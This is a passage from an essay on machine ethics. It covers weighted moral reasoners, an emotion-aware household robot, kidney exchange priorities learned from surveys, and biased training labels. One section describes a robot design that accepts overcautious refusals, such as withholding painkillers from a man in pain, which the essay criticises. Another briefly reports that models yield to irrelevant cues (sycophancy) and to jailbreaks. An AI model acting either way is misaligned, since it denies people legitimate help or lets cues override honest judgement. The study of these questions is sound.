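If he refuses because of a long-held religious belief, the ethicists would accept his decision. In this case, accepting it scores 1 for autonomy, but its morality is 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, so trying again would score higher. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any action that fully respects autonomy.

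With this rule, the program agreed with the ethicists in all six cases Pontier and Hoorn tried. In one case, a patient who believes he is fated to be an outcast refuses simple surgery to remove a growth from his face, and the program recommends trying again only because 0.52 is slightly more than 0.5. Medical ethics supports the order of the three weights but not their exact values, so agreement in these six cases is weak evidence that the program would agree with ethicists in a new one.

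Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, joined this reasoner to a model of emotion. The combined program chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction:

expected satisfaction = *w*₁ × morality + *w*₂ × expected utility + *w*₃ × expected emotional state

Expected utility measures how well the action serves the agent's own goals. The closer the agent expects the action to bring its emotions to the ones it wants, the higher the last term is. For example, if the agent wants excitement and believes that shoplifting will produce an excitement level of 0.6, that belief counts in favour of shoplifting.

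With invented numbers, a housing officer modelled in this way might rate her options as follows:

| Who gets the room | Morality | Own goals | Own emotional state | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| The friend | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Once the officer's feelings get more weight, she gives her friend the room because she expects to feel better afterwards. This is a believable model of a human officer, but it would be a bad way to program a machine.

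In the main test, Pontier and colleagues asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. They tuned the model on half of the answers and used it to predict the other half. The full model predicted better than versions that used only morality, only self-interest or only emotion. This is also evidence about how people choose rather than how a machine should. Pontier and Hoorn had already written that moral reasoning should always determine a medical adviser's final decision. They thought a companion robot might give it less weight, partly because people can find morally perfect characters boring.

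The combined program also has a more useful feature, which is how it represents another person's ability to decide. It calculates positive autonomy, the capacity to make a considered choice, by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

positive autonomy = information × cognitive functioning × reflection

The exhausted woman who signed away her flat at midnight might get 0.8 for information, 0.3 for cognitive functioning and 0.2 for reflection. Multiplying these scores gives 0.048, so her signature counts for almost nothing. Averaging them would give 0.43 and make the signature look nearly half valid. Multiplication seems right here, because knowing what a form means doesn't help someone who is too tired to think about it. Pontier and colleagues report that the program's decisions agreed with the verdicts of Dutch health judges, but someone still has to determine scores such as the 0.3 for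 her cognitive functioning.

### Refusing to fetch a knife

Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Good Things Come in Trees*, designed a household robot that takes its user's emotions into account when he asks it to fetch something. The robot uses a behaviour tree, a set of checks that a program runs through in a fixed order, and fetches the object only if the request passes all of them.

One check places the user in a zone based on his valence (how pleasant his emotion is) and arousal (how strongly his body is reacting). In the red zone, which is mostly extreme anger, the robot refuses nearly all requests for dangerous or mind-altering objects. In the orange zone, which includes extreme sadness, it makes extra checks because of the risk of suicide. Milder bad moods fall in the yellow zone, which has fewer checks, and the green zone is safe.

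The robot also stores the last request. If the user asks for a dangerous object, the robot limits what he can have next for a 30-minute waiting period. For mind-altering objects, including medicines that someone could overdose on, the period is four hours.

The robot won't bring a furious man a kitchen knife, but it will bring him a blanket. His anger is morally relevant because it is evidence of what he might do with the knife. If he complains, anyone can follow the tree to find the check that his request failed.

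The design assumes that sensors can detect what the user feels, which is doubtful. A man in severe pain may look furious, and the robot could refuse to bring his painkillers. Tuttösí and colleagues would rather the robot be too cautious, since the average user can fetch the object himself. But this caution won't keep the knife from a furious man who can walk, and it may leave a man who can't walk without his medicine. Tuttösí and colleagues explain how someone could test the design but report no tests.

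### Which patient gets the kidney?

The designers of these systems chose the weights and zones themselves. Another approach is to learn them from other people's moral judgements. Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and colleagues tried this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but two sets may tie. For instance, one patient might be able to swap with either of two others, so one of those two will miss out. The standard algorithm may choose between them based on a technical detail of the software.

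The researchers first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and four that it ought not to. These are some of the results:

| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| Other health problems | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

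They kept the three most popular features and gave each of them two values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old. Before diagnosis, the patient had drunk alcohol either once a month or five times a day. The patient was now either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in each of the 28 pairs.

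The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94 per cent of comparisons. A healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56.1 per cent, and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer won 43.5 per cent.

A common way to turn such choices into weights is to give each kind of patient a score, so that the chance of choosing one over another is its score divided by the sum of both scores. If the scores are 3 and 1, the chance of choosing the higher-scoring patient is three in four.

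Freedman and colleagues used the weights only to break ties, so no patient could be worth more than two others. In simulations, the exact weights mattered little as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. Prioritizing patients at all made a large difference to those with hard-to-match combinations of blood types. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and would not use weights from an online survey in practice without involving doctors, patients and policymakers.

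The list of features also depends on how researchers ask. Freedman and colleagues had mentioned age as an example, which probably made it more popular. They also suspect that more people would have approved of considering criminal records if asked directly. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, cites earlier studies in which people treated criminal record and dependants as relevant. Researchers have since studied heart transplants too, in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026).

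When a program learns from people's choices, those choices are its training labels, the answers it tries to reproduce. If tiredness changes a person's choices, it also changes the labels. Freedman and colleagues showed each participant the pairs in random order, so tiredness late in the survey didn't consistently affect the same pairs. They also swapped the two patients' positions on the screen for half the participants. Tiredness could still make the answers noisier, but it was unlikely to favour one kind of patient. A program that learns from a housing office's old files doesn't have this protection, because nobody randomised the order in which the officer saw applicants.

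### The hungry officer's old scores

Suppose the office trains a program on the officer's past scores, and its records show how long she had gone without food each time. With invented numbers, her scores follow this formula:

score = danger + 0.4 × distress − 0.5 × hours since she ate

Two of her past applicants were A and B:

| Applicant | Danger | Distress | Hours since she ate | Her score | Score with hours set to 0 |
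|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

She ranked B first, although A was in more danger and equally distressed. A program that copied her perfectly would do the same.

Deleting the hours column before training works reasonably well if the time of day is unrelated to the strength of the cases. But suppose the office sees urgent applicants first, so that each extra point of danger means seeing the officer an hour earlier on average. Late applicants then get low scores both because they are in less danger and because she is hungrier. Without the hours column, the weight the program learns for danger will also include the effect of her hunger. If distress is unrelated to the time of day, that weight will be 1.5 instead of 1.

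This can change who gets a room. The next table leaves out a constant that is the same for everyone:

| Applicant | Danger | Distress | Score without hunger | Score after deleting the hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | 5 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 9.2 | 12.2 |

By the officer's own standards, D should get the room, but the program gives it to C. Similarly, prisoners without lawyers tended to be heard late in the Israeli parole sessions, so a program trained on data that omits the order of cases would treat part of any fatigue effect as an effect of having no lawyer.

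A safer method is to keep the column during training, so that the program can estimate the effect of hunger, and then set the hours to the same value for everyone when it makes decisions. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) for characteristics such as race, which a program should not use but which are related to others that it may use. In the housing example, the program would estimate that each hour lowers an applicant's score by half a point. With the hours set to 0 for everyone, it would rank A above B and D above C.

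The method works only for states that somebody has recorded, and an office is unlikely to record its staff's tempers. The records must also include some urgent applicants who came late and some less urgent ones who came early, or the program can't separate the effect of the officer's hunger from that of the applicant's danger. Hunger might also make the officer care less about distress, as well as subtracting points. The choice of a common value for hunger would then affect the ranking, and the office would have to decide at what hour she judges best. The program would still copy any mistakes she makes straight after lunch.

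### A test in two parts

However a program works, an office can test it by changing one fact at a time and looking at the decision:

- changing an irrelevant state must leave the decision unchanged;
- changing a relevant state must be able to alter it.

The machine must both ignore irrelevant states and weigh relevant ones. A program that gives the room to whoever comes first in the alphabet is unaffected by anyone's mood, but it also ignores hunger and fear. A program that responds to every emotional word would take hunger and fear into account, but irrelevant moods would also affect its decisions.

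A relevant state doesn't have to change every decision. If the hours stay the same, raising B's distress from 5 to 7 gives B a score of 9.8, still below A's 10. Raising it to 8 gives 10.2, so B gets the room. Testers should therefore use close cases and check that the change goes in the right direction.

Testers also need to change the state itself, not only the form entry that records it. Suppose the officer writes shorter notes when she is hungry, and the program reads her notes. Changing the recorded hours since her last meal from 0 to 4 won't affect the decision, so the program will seem to pass, even though her hunger still affects the decision through the notes. To catch this, testers could compare her notes on similar applicants from before and after lunch.

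The general's appeal was a test of this kind, because the precedent was relevant to his guilt and his later regret was not. GPT-4o took the precedent into account and ignored the regret, while the federal judges, as a group, seem to have done the opposite.

Saim and Jiang also combined the two parts by adding the same emotion to reasonable and unreasonable claims. They counted reversed rankings and also measured what they call contrast collapse, where the emotion narrows the gap between the two kinds of claim. Suppose a model rates the reasonable claims at 5.5 on average and the unreasonable ones at 2.5, but at 4.5 and 3.5 once everyone is afraid. The ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1, so another irrelevant detail could reverse the order more easily.

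Models can also respond too little to emotion. Saim and Jiang cite a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, which used dilemmas from the same online forum and found that models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. Making a model less sensitive to all emotion could therefore improve its results on one part of the test and worsen them on the other.

### Reducing the unwanted influence

Steering a model towards calm may change how it handles relevant emotions as well as irrelevant ones. Training can be more selective. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues took prompts with irrelevant cues, such as hints about the answer the user wants, and trained models to respond as they would without the cues. This made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues.

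The researchers had a different aim, but a developer could adapt their method to reduce emotional influence. She could add "I am terrified" to housing applications and train the model to rank them as it did without that sentence. However, an applicant's terror might be the first sign that her landlord has threatened her, and a model trained only this way could learn to ignore it. The training examples would also have to include applications in which fear should change the ranking, and someone would have to decide which applications those are.

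Another option is to have a model read the letters and fill in a form for each applicant, and have a rule-based program rank the forms without seeing the letters. The tone of a letter then can't affect the ranking directly, but it can still affect how the model fills in the form. When Zhou steered a model towards fear, most of the effect came from how it described the buildings. The form will also miss any detail that has no box. An office could have the model fill in the form twice, once from the original letter and once from a version without the emotional wording, and ask a person to look at any differences.

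### Who decides what counts?

All these methods require someone to decide that the woman's distress is relevant and the officer's breakfast is not. That is a moral judgement, so a critic can rightly say that the machine only moves human moral judgement to an earlier stage. But the officer also decides what is relevant, usually without telling anyone. A designer who writes these decisions down gives other people something to dispute. Pontier and Hoorn quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest".

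Legislators can decide part of the list, as they do when they forbid officials to consider race. Within those limits, an office could survey the public, as Freedman and colleagues did. Experts may add less than one might expect. Freedman and colleagues note that medical training doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children. People who have been homeless should also have a say, since they may know about needs that officials and the public overlook.

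A survey alone isn't enough. Freedman and colleagues found that most people did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, but in a more prejudiced society the same procedure might have included it. Relying on a survey also overrides minority views. The algorithm counts age even though ten people thought it should not.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, argues that not acting is also a moral choice, and that it gives up whatever good the machine could do. The survey makes this point in response to the view that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about what is right. If the housing office left the room empty until everyone agreed about distress, the woman would spend another night in the car.

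The office could instead run the program under each disputed view. Suppose some officials think distress should not count in addition to danger. A beats B by 10 to 9 if distress counts and by 8 to 7 if it doesn't, so the program can give A the room even though the officials disagree. But D beats C by 9.2 to 9 if distress counts and loses to C by 7 to 6 if it doesn't. A person should decide that case and give reasons, so the applicant who loses can appeal.
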